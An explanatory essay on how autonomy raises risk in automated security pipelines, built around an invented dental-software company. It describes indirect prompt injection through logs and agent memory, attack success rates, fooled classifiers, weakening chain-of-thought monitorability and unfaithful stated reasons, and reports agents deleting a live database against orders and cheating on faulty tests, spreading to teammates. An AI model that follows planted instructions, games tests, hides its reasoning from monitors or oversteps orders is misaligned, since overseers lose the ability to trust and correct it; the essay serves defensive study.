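# Risks that grow with autonomy in automated security pipelines

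## How automated security pipelines work

A security pipeline is a chain of software that collects security data or program code, analyses it and acts on the result. Organisations that write their own software usually run two. One checks computers and accounts for signs of intrusion, and the other checks new code for flaws before customers receive it. For years people made most of the judgements, while fixed scripts and statistical detectors handled the routine ones. Since 2025 organisations have also been giving work to agents, which are language models that choose and carry out steps on their own with tools such as a command line or a cloud account.

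Automation lets a small team handle more alerts and code than its members could read. It also gives software more autonomy, which is how much a system may read, decide and do without a person's approval, and for how long. Four risks grow with autonomy. The people responsible may be unable to find out in time what a system did or why. Attackers may plant false data in the material it learns from, take over its agents, or use automation, their own or the defenders', to carry out attacks.

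An invented company, Pellworth, shows where these risks arise. It sells appointment-booking software to dental practices and has 900 employees, about sixty of them developers. It also has a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch its networks and respond to attacks. Eight people staff the SOC around the clock. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that two to ten people was the most common SOC size and that 79% of SOCs run day and night.

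### A suspicious login

At 3:10 one morning, someone signs in to a Pellworth payroll clerk's account with the correct password, but from a country where the clerk has never worked. The sign-in server logs the time, account, network address, browser type and outcome. This log entry is a piece of telemetry, the term for the logs, alerts and measurements that machines send to defenders. Within seconds, a small program forwards the entry to a central store that also holds records from laptops, mail servers and cloud accounts. Pellworth's server generates some fields in the entry itself, such as the time, but it copies others, such as the browser type, from whatever text the connecting machine sends.

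Two detectors read the store. The first is a rule that fires when one account signs in from two places too far apart to fly between in the time separating the two logins. The clerk last signed in from home nine hours earlier, which is long enough for a flight, so the rule does not fire. The second detector is a statistical model of the clerk's habits, built from ninety days of logins. An unfamiliar country, an unfamiliar device and an odd hour each add to its score. The total crosses a threshold, and the detector raises an alert.

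Most alerts are false because honest logins far outnumber attacks. If Pellworth's staff sign in 9,000 times a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest logins, it raises 90 false alerts a day, or 2,700 a month. If attackers break into one account a month, there is one real alert for every 2,700 false ones. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alerts, but the detector would miss more attacks.

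Logins are only one of many sources of alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half of them uninvestigated. At 3,000 alerts a day, eight people working forty-hour weeks would have about 55 seconds for each alert if they did nothing else.

A person or program therefore has to triage the alerts, deciding which are real, which matter and which can be closed. For the clerk's login, that means finding out whether she is travelling, whether the company recognises the device, and what the session has done since. At Pellworth, an agent does the initial triage. It finds from the logs that the session has opened the page where employees change their bank details, and from the staff calendar that the clerk is not on leave, so it marks the alert as an attack.

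That verdict starts a playbook, a prewritten sequence of responses that software runs when a given alert appears. This playbook ends the session, locks the account, opens a ticket and wakes the analyst on call. If the verdict is wrong, the clerk cannot run payroll until somebody unlocks the account, and she will complain. If the agent instead mistakes a malicious login for a harmless one, it closes the alert, no playbook runs, and quite possibly no person ever looks at the login.

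### A code change

Pellworth's other pipeline starts when a developer changes a program. This week's change adds a button that lets a dental practice download its appointments as a spreadsheet. The developer submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main code. The pull request starts the CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, the automated system that builds, tests and releases software whenever its code changes.

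A fresh virtual machine fetches the code, builds it and runs the tests. A vulnerability scanner then compares the program's outside libraries with published lists of flawed versions. It also searches the code for patterns that are usually dangerous, such as text from a web form passing straight into a database query. The scanner finds one outdated library.

The new code has a worse fault. It checks that whoever requests the spreadsheet has logged in, but not that they work at the practice whose appointments it contains, so any dentist could download any other dentist's patient list. A scanner that matches general patterns will tend to miss this, because spotting the mistake requires knowing what Pellworth's product is for.

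So Pellworth adds an AI reviewer. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes one such product, Codex Security. It can review a pull request when it opens and again after every later change, reading the changed lines and relevant surrounding code. It lists its findings, each with a severity, evidence and a suggested repair. Customers can set the check to fail when a finding reaches a chosen severity, which at Pellworth stops the change from going further. OpenAI recommends keeping the conventional scanners alongside it and leaves an engineer to decide whether to apply a repair. The version that developers run on their own machines has fewer controls. A scan uses the permissions of the person who started it and does not pause for approval, and OpenAI tells users to remove unrelated credentials beforehand.

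Once an engineer approves the corrected change, the pipeline packages the program and installs it on Pellworth's servers, which requires keys to those servers. A program running inside the pipeline may therefore be able to access much more than the code under review.

### Playbook, detector, agent

The two pipelines contain three kinds of automation, and they fail in different ways.

People wrote every step of the playbook. The same alert produces the same actions each time, and anyone can read the script to find out why an account was locked. If the people who wrote it failed to foresee a case, the playbook mishandles every such alert in the same way until someone edits it. The travel rule, with its nine-hour gap, works the same way.

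The learned detector gets its criteria from training on past logins, not from a person. Training sets its internal numbers, which rarely translate into a reason that a person could check. Engineers can still measure how often it errs by testing it on logins they have already labelled, and it can only produce a score. But its behaviour depends on its training data, so if Pellworth retrains it every month, each month's logs help determine what it classes as normal the next month.

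Neither an agent's steps nor the form of its result is fixed in advance. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts classical monitoring, which applies fixed thresholds and rules to predefined streams of data, with monitoring by agents that remember earlier events, extend the search to related users and machines, and fetch more logs when a first finding seems to warrant it. Pellworth's agent might check whether other accounts had connected from the same address as the false clerk, although no one wrote that step down. It might also skip the check the next night on a very similar alert. This flexibility is the reason to buy an agent, but it also makes the agent's work harder to audit. The survey grades AI systems by autonomy, from fixed single responses to continuous planning and learning, and labels the top grade hard to audit for this reason.

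Real systems mix the three. Pellworth's agent reads a detector's score and starts a playbook. Lazer and colleagues describe Argos, a system in which a language model writes detection rules that people can read. This makes Argos easier to audit, but it only detects and explains, and does not act.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Agents have one further property that the older kinds of automation lack. A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that software has turned into numbers. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token,

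$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n),$$

picks one, appends it and repeats. When Pellworth's agent takes up the login alert, the software around the model builds the sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by laying texts end to end: Pellworth's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the alert, the log lines. To act, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software carries out the request with the agent's permissions and adds the result to the end of the sequence, as more text.

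Pellworth's instructions to the agent and everything the agent has read about the case are therefore in the same sequence of tokens. Markers show where the instructions stop and the logs start, and developers train models to follow the instructions and treat the logs as material to analyse. Trained models tend to do this, often strongly, but text in the logs can still influence what they do, because every earlier token can affect the next one, whoever wrote it.

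Conventional software can keep instructions separate from data. A carefully written program sends a database the query through one channel and the user's text through another, so the database treats the text as a value whatever words it contains. Language models in general use have no separate channel for data. Anyone who can get text into a place an agent reads, such as a log, a ticket, a code comment or the browser field in the clerk's login record, can try to plant instructions there for the agent to follow. This technique is called indirect prompt injection.

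### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The search for flaws in code has changed fastest. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was holding back from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. More than forty other organisations received access. Anthropic said in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found nearly all of the vulnerabilities it identified without human steering. One had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

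By 22 May, Anthropic and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). People could not check, report and repair flaws as fast as the model found them, and some maintainers of open-source projects asked Anthropic to slow down. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, and that many existing partners were by then also using the model to write patches and to check software before release.

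Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source part of this work. On 2 November it showed:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, up from 1,129 in May. In some cases, this was because the maintainers wanted them that way.

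VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, judges the record much more harshly. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which does not match the separate tally of 629. Garrity also reported that the maintainers of curl, a common data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and confirmed six, all of low severity. The outside firms' confirmation rate was much higher, at 94%, but it covers only the findings they reviewed, and Anthropic counts a bug as valid even when the maintainer does not intend to fix it. On either tally, fewer than 2% of the candidates had led to a recorded fix.

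OpenAI launched a comparable programme, Daybreak, on 11 May, according to Jungco's *OpenAI's Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities* (2026). By 22 June, Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 codebases, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had determined by itself that over 500,000 were fixed. OpenAI also wrote that people remain in control of which changes to apply. That can be true even though software made most of the judgements that a problem had been fixed.

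Anthropic makes a similar promise for its code-scanning product, *Claude Security*, which drafts repairs on a schedule but ships none without the customer's approval. These are vendors' descriptions of how their products should work. The vendors give no figures on how carefully busy engineers read suggested repairs after they have already reviewed many.

US government policy favours wider use of AI-enabled defensive tools. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, directs officials to expand programmes that improve these tools and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain them. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Developers may voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models, and the order's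 section on those models authorises no licensing requirement. The order does not limit what a defensive tool may do without a person's approval. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services, the same kind of organisations the order is meant to help.

SOCs have moved more slowly, or at least in a less organised way. The best non-vendor figures come from a survey by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, although vendors sponsor it. SANS (2026) surveyed 444 people, most commonly SOC analysts, and found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% have built them into a defined workflow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. Some 38% use vendors' tools without customising them, 31% customise them and 20% build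 their own. According to the survey report, analysts are "reaching for AI tools individually", often with no organisational structure for validating the results. The foreword to Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* contrasts attackers, who adapt in hours, with the SOC, which "adapts in years".

The 79% figure combines AI and machine learning, so a SOC with a ten-year-old anomaly detector counts the same as one with an agent that closes alerts overnight. An agent trusted to do that would presumably need a defined workflow, which suggests that well under 36% of SOCs have such an agent. Pellworth is ahead of most SOCs because its agent can start a playbook at three in the morning.

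## What autonomy means in a security pipeline, and why risk grows with it

Pellworth's triage agent can start a playbook that locks an account before anyone has looked at the alert. Its autonomy also includes how much it may read, how long it works between inspections, and whether it keeps notes from one night to the next. Pellworth could change any of these without changing the rest.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model for groups of agents, divides autonomy into task duration, range of actions, openness of the environment, delegated authority and the ability to create more agents. It does not use a single autonomy score because risk comes from combinations of these factors. For a security pipeline, memory also belongs on the list, and range of actions and delegated authority are easier to treat as one factor.

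### Five separate quantities

The first quantity is how much the system may read. Pellworth's agent reads alerts, login records and the staff calendar. Each additional source adds context, and most also add text written by people Pellworth does not employ. Most of the text in a mailbox, for example, comes from such people.

Autonomy also depends on what the system may do without approval. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) distinguishes recommending a firewall change from deploying one, and temporary containment from a lasting change of policy. A system that can only lock a payroll clerk's account for an hour has much less power than one that can permanently delete a firewall rule.

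Run length is the time an agent works before a person looks at the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median run of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so people may still be supervising long runs.

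Memory carries the effect of one task into the next. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, write an agent's memory at step $t$ as

$$m_t = F(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $m_{t-1}$ is the previous memory, $a_{t-1}$ the last action and $o_t$ what the agent has just observed. Each memory is built partly from the one before. If an attacker gets Pellworth's agent to note in March that logins from a certain address belong to the auditors, the note can still close an alert in June. An agent without memory would have to meet the false text again.

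Finally, an agent may direct other agents. To investigate the clerk's login, the triage agent could start one helper to search her mail and another to examine her laptop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends generally giving helpers only some of their creator's permissions. It also warns that more agents produce more actions and messages for a person to follow. Several agents are also harder to stop than one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes immediately cancelling access along the whole chain of delegation when one agent behaves suspiciously.

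### Why one level is not enough

Engineers have usually put autonomy on a single scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment by remote control. The scales now used for AI define their levels differently. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025), a level 3 system develops its own objectives. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues), a level 3 agent takes the lead but consults its user about preferences and expertise. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an A3 agent acts alone within set limits and delegation to other agents is reserved for A4, whereas *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* includes delegation at A3.

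Even a single agreed scale of autonomy would not show how much an agent can do. Suppose Pellworth runs two agents that never ask for approval. One merges duplicate alerts, and the other can disable any account in the company, including the administrators'. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how far a system operates without its user, so both agents would rank equally high. They make the same point with an agent that runs all day unsupervised but has only a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy but can do very little.

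In Anthropic's data, two groups of tool calls had the same autonomy score but very different risk scores. Anthropic had its Claude model score 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, for autonomy, then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Routine checks on the health of computer systems and planting backdoors to steal access keys both scored 8.0 for autonomy, but the checks scored 1.1 for risk and the backdoors scored 6.0. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were tests. Because a model did the scoring, differences of a fraction of a point mean little, but a gap of almost five points is hard to dismiss.

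Surveys that compare levels of autonomy find that risk rises with autonomy. Su and colleagues rate traditional AI, standalone language models and agents on eight attack surfaces, such as memory, tools and the user interface. They rate agents as high-risk on all eight and traditional AI as high-risk on none. In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the effect of an error at three tiers. In an agent that only reasons, a false belief produces a wrong statement. In an agent with tools, it produces a wrong operation, and in a network of agents, it can spread from one agent to the next.

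These mechanisms are plausible, but the researchers assigned the ratings by judgement, not measurement. Each step up the scale also adds several capabilities at once. Su and colleagues introduce memory, multi-step planning and tool use together at level 3, so their scale cannot show which of them causes most of the danger.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

The argument that risk grows with autonomy works better without levels. It rests on four claims:

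1. Attackers write much of what a security pipeline reads.
2. Language models sometimes obey instructions they find in that material.
3. Autonomy removes checks between a model's judgement and the action that follows.
4. The system's permissions determine how much damage the action does.

An agent that simply makes a mistake, with no attacker involved, needs only the last two.

Attackers and other outsiders write much of what a security pipeline reads. A large part of a SOC's job is reading what attackers produce, such as phishing emails, malware and an intruder's commands. In a code pipeline, outsiders write the libraries and, in open-source projects, many of the pull requests. Some streams contain much less attacker-written material. Nearly all of Pellworth's login alerts come from honest staff, and the server generates its own timestamps. The general claim still holds, mainly because attackers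 can choose how much they send. Anyone on the internet can try to log in, and someone who wants an agent to read a planted sentence can behave suspiciously on purpose, as often as it takes.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers often would not, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of attack,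 reports higher average rates, with 19.6% of attack runs counted as compromised by a model acting as judge and 15.4% by an automatic check. Those averages include older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini.

Newer systems can do much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with the product's safeguards on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the newer ones, which a determined attacker would do. The true success rate against the Claude models could also be above zero. If it were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would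 still all fail about one time in twenty.

Autonomy removes a person's approval, but that approval may have been a weak check. Anthropic's article also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in a test environment. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully.

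Anthropic makes the classifier and published these results to explain why it was turning the classifier on by default. The testers had none of their own data at stake, and a SOC analyst deciding whether to disconnect her own company's server would presumably take more care. The commands were also undisguised. Apollo Research, a safety company, built attacks meant to fool the classifier, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Even with these limits, the third claim needs narrowing. Greater autonomy raises risk when nothing effective replaces the person, but sometimes the replacement works better than the person did.

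Permissions limit what an agent can do directly, and an instruction is a poor substitute for them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit order to change nothing. A saved snapshot made recovery possible, so the damage depended on the agent's access and on whether anyone could undo the action.

But an agent's permissions do not cap the harm from inaction. If Pellworth allowed its triage agent only to close alerts, the agent could still close the alert about the clerk's account and leave an intruder free to redirect salaries. The size of that loss would depend on what the intruder could reach.

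### Putting the claims into one formula

The four claims combine into a rough estimate of the expected loss over a given period:

$$\text{expected loss} = N \times p \times (1 - r) \times L.$$

$N$ is the number of hostile items the system reads, and $p$ is the chance that each one causes it to take a bad action. $r$ is the share of those actions that a person or a program stops in time, and $L$ is the average loss per action that gets through.

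Suppose Pellworth's agent reads 2,000 hostile items a month and each has a 0.5% chance of steering it. That gives an expected 10 bad actions a month. The table shows the results under three arrangements, assuming that ten times the permissions leads to ten times the loss per action. All figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Share stopped | Actions that get through | Loss per action | Expected monthly loss |
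|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong check, narrow permissions | 90% | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Weak check, narrow permissions | 20% | 8 | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Weak check, tenfold permissions | 20% | 8 | $100,000 | $800,000 |

The loss in the last row is 80 times the loss in the first, even though the model is the same and attackers fool it equally often. In Anthropic's experiment, the strong check was a program and the weak one was a person.

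Each of the five quantities changes a term in the formula. Wider reading raises $N$. Memory also raises $N$, because the agent rereads a planted note every time it consults its records. A long run lowers $r$ if nobody checks it until the end. Broader powers raise $L$, and so does directing other agents, since one bad decision can lead to several actions. The terms also affect one another. In one experiment, forbidding the agent to act reduced hijacking itself, which would make $p$ depend partly on permissions.

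Multiplying $N$ by $p$ assumes that attacks keep working at a steady rate. In the competition, successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, which gives this assumption some support. This assumption matters most when $p$ is small. Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.09% against its latest models with no additional safeguards. At 2,000 hostile items a month, that would still produce nearly two bad actions a month.

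### When the checker has the same blind spots

The formula also treats $r$ as a fixed property of the check, but Ghanem's article explains why it may not be. The same family of models may now write a company's code, defend its systems and test them for flaws. If the models share training data and methods, they may also share blind spots, so one model may tend to miss the same flaws that another tends to introduce.

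Let $b$ be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in a given situation, and $t$ the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \operatorname{Cov}(b,t).$$

If the builder and reviewer fail independently, the covariance is zero and the rate of escaped flaws is the product of their average failure rates. More flaws escape when the two tend to fail in the same situations, because the covariance is then positive.

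Ghanem measures the reviewer's independence from the builder with a ratio, $\rho$, which is the reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A value of 1 means independence, and a higher value means that the two tend to fail together. Suppose a model writes 100 changes for Pellworth and 10 contain a flaw like the one that exposed every practice's patient list. The reviewing model misses 20% of such flaws when testers plant them, so it should miss two of the 10. If it misses six, its miss rate on the builder's own flaws is 60%, and $\rho$ is 3. With the same $\rho$, the strong check in the table would miss 30% of the agent's own bad actions instead of the 10% it misses when they are planted, and three a month would get through instead of one.

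Ghanem cites two studies that give direct evidence of shared failure. In the first, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents based on 23 models write 48 versions of one program. Many versions failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Still, taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the second, by Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. No one has measured $\rho$ across building, defending and testing together, and Ghanem labels that part of the argument a hypothesis.

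Hijacking shows a similar pattern. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A second model from another vendor may therefore stop crude attacks but not the best ones. The problem is worse with several copies of one model, because a text that hijacks one copy will probably hijack the rest. The expected number of bad actions may stay the same, but they are likely to happen all at once.

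People's errors are not automatically independent of a machine's either. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Conventional tools can be a better second check for the faults they cover. A program that detects memory errors does not rely on a language model's assumptions about what normal code looks like, although it can't determine who should see a patient list.

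### How much autonomy defensive systems have

Researchers who build defensive agents tend to keep a person involved. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) classified 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems from the research literature on a scale from 0 (only recommends) to 3 (carries out whole tasks with little or no human involvement).

| Share of systems | Offensive | Defensive |
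|---|---|---|
| Can execute at least some actions (levels 1–3) | 100% | 85.7% |
| Work with little or no human involvement (level 3) | 83.0% | 14.3% |
| Keep some form of human approval (levels 0–2) | 17.0% | 85.7% |

The gap in execution authority is 100% against 85.7% when copilots, which assist a human operator, are counted as able to execute. It is much wider at full autonomy. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in aims and risk tolerance as well as technical ability. An offensive agent in a sandbox can break things without harming a customer, while a defensive agent that disconnects the wrong server can stop a business. The survey covers research systems, so it does not show how much freedom companies or criminals give the agents they use.

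### The cost of waiting for a person

The strongest objection is that the formula includes only the downsides of autonomy. Slow responses also cost money, and people make mistakes. Many organisations already leave a large share of their alerts uninvestigated, so the alternative to an agent's verdict is often no verdict. Some attacks also move too fast for approval. Ghanem gives the example of a computer that is already sending stolen data out of the network, where waiting for approval may mean losing the data.

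Fully automated systems have also done well in tests. DARPA, the US military's research agency, prohibited human help in the final of its 2025 AI Cyber Challenge. According to Ghanem, the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 previously unknown ones in real open-source code, at about $152 per task. The contest was a good place to run these systems unsupervised because no live service depended on their patches.

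The same calculation can account for this objection. Suppose Pellworth suffers one real intrusion a month, each hour of delay costs $5,000, and the agent responds four hours sooner than a person would. Autonomy then saves $20,000 a month. That is more than the $10,000 loss under the strong check and narrow permissions, so Pellworth should let the agent act. With a weak check it should not, because the loss is $80,000 or $800,000. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that the right decision can change while the model stays the same.

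The need for speed is therefore a sound objection to requiring a person's approval for every action. Ghanem accepts this for urgent actions, provided that a person has decided in advance which reversible steps the software may take. The objection gives weaker support to other kinds of autonomy. It justifies letting Pellworth's agent lock the payroll clerk's account at 3:10 in the morning, but permanently deleting a firewall rule can usually wait until the analysts have had time to look.

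## Opaque decisions: why errors in automated defence go unseen

Pellworth's analysts can reverse a bad decision only if they find out about it. A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot find out in time what it did or why. An opaque system may still be right nearly every time. Pellworth's travel rule is transparent, since anyone can read it, but it missed the intruder in the payroll clerk's account.

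Suppose the triage agent had closed the alert about that login as harmless. Four things could keep an analyst from discovering the mistake or its cause:

1. The verdict came out of a computation that nobody can read.
2. The agent gave a reason, but something else determined the verdict.
3. The log leaves out something the agent read, remembered or received from another agent.
4. The agent closed so many alerts that night that nobody looks at this one.

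Each needs a different remedy. More logging, for example, does not make the computation readable, and it gives the analysts more to read.

### Computation that nobody can read

Pellworth could record every number inside the model and still not know why it closed the alert, because the numbers have no labels. Researchers can recover some of their meaning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested the model DeepSeek-14B on 200 tasks that involved looking for vulnerabilities in code. They trained small classifiers to tell from the model's internal numbers whether its written analysis included a given step, such as tracing where a piece of data goes. These classifiers did well, but others that read only the written analysis did about as well.

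Li and colleagues then blocked the part of the model's internal activity that they had linked to identifying a vulnerability. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they blocked randomly chosen parts. The activity they identified therefore influences verdicts, but this finding is far from enough to explain any individual verdict.

Defenders therefore rely on the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, but this text may be less useful in some newer models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says that the model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought. Forkast attributes the less legible reasoning to recurrent depth, a technique in which a model repeats part of its internal computation before writing anything.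 OpenAI points out that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall, so a newer model may behave better and still be harder to check.

### Stated reasons that are not the real ones

Suppose the agent writes that it closed the alert because the user entered the correct password. The analyst checks, finds that this is true and moves on. But the deciding factor was an old note in the agent's memory that wrongly listed the login's address as the auditors'. The stated reason is true but unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect what determined the decision.

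Researchers often measure faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, first without and then with a hint that points to one of the answers. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does. In 2025 tests, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

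*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, it was only 53.9%. Three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models are unreliable.

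Where the acknowledgement appears matters to a SOC. By a keyword count, Young found it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. If Pellworth's tickets contain only the agent's final answer, the company should also store the chain of thought. Some vendors release only a summary, however, and Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove the hesitations and corrections a reviewer would want to see.

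*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a different test, in which researchers delete one written step at a time and see whether the answer changes. The paper reports that fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. In o4-mini, a model trained to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks. One task was judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, which a capable model can presumably do without writing anything down.

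Written reasoning seems to be more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) supports this with tests on eleven models, although its hint experiment does not distinguish between a model that failed to decode a complicated hint and one that chose not to use it. If the pattern holds in a SOC, an agent's one-line reason for closing a routine alert deserves less trust than its account of a long investigation, and routine alerts make up most of triage.

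### Records with pieces missing

Even a faithful reason is hard to check if the log lacks the information it was based on. The harness, the code that runs between calls to the model, usually logs prompts and tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the critical failures happen when the harness moves information from one place to another, a step that ordinary logs do not record.

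When an agent's working text grows too long, the harness condenses it. The condensed version may omit an analyst's instruction never to close payroll alerts, or any mention of the attack itself. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, condensing preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average.

Some influences on a model's decisions do not appear in the text it receives. To save time, the server that runs a model keeps the results of processing earlier text. In other cited tests, the harness abandoned a line of work and deleted its text, but the server kept the old results. These changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, with no sign of the cause in the text sent to the model.

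Shah and Kathrotia propose an audit record for every such transfer, including reading a source, condensing text, writing to memory and passing work to another agent. Each record holds the source of the content, a digital fingerprint of it and any approval that applied. It also holds a fingerprint of the previous record, so deleting a record leaves a visible break. The harness keeps the records where the agent cannot change them.

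They tested the scheme on 240 runs, half of them with a planted fault, and measured how often the records identified the exact step that had caused the failure:

| Records kept | Faulty runs with the cause identified |
|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's steps | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% |
| Full transfer records without the origins of content | 48.3% |

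The faults matched the kinds of failure that the records were designed to catch, so the figure for real incidents would probably be lower than 98.3%, though the gap is still large. A thousand records take up about half a megabyte, and writing each one typically takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Checking whether a summary preserved an instruction takes more computation because it needs another call to a model.

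Missing records also hinder researchers. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, lists incomplete records of what agents did among the obstacles to comparing and reproducing experiments.

### Behaviour that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also change one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly.

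Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of submissions. Software marked a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

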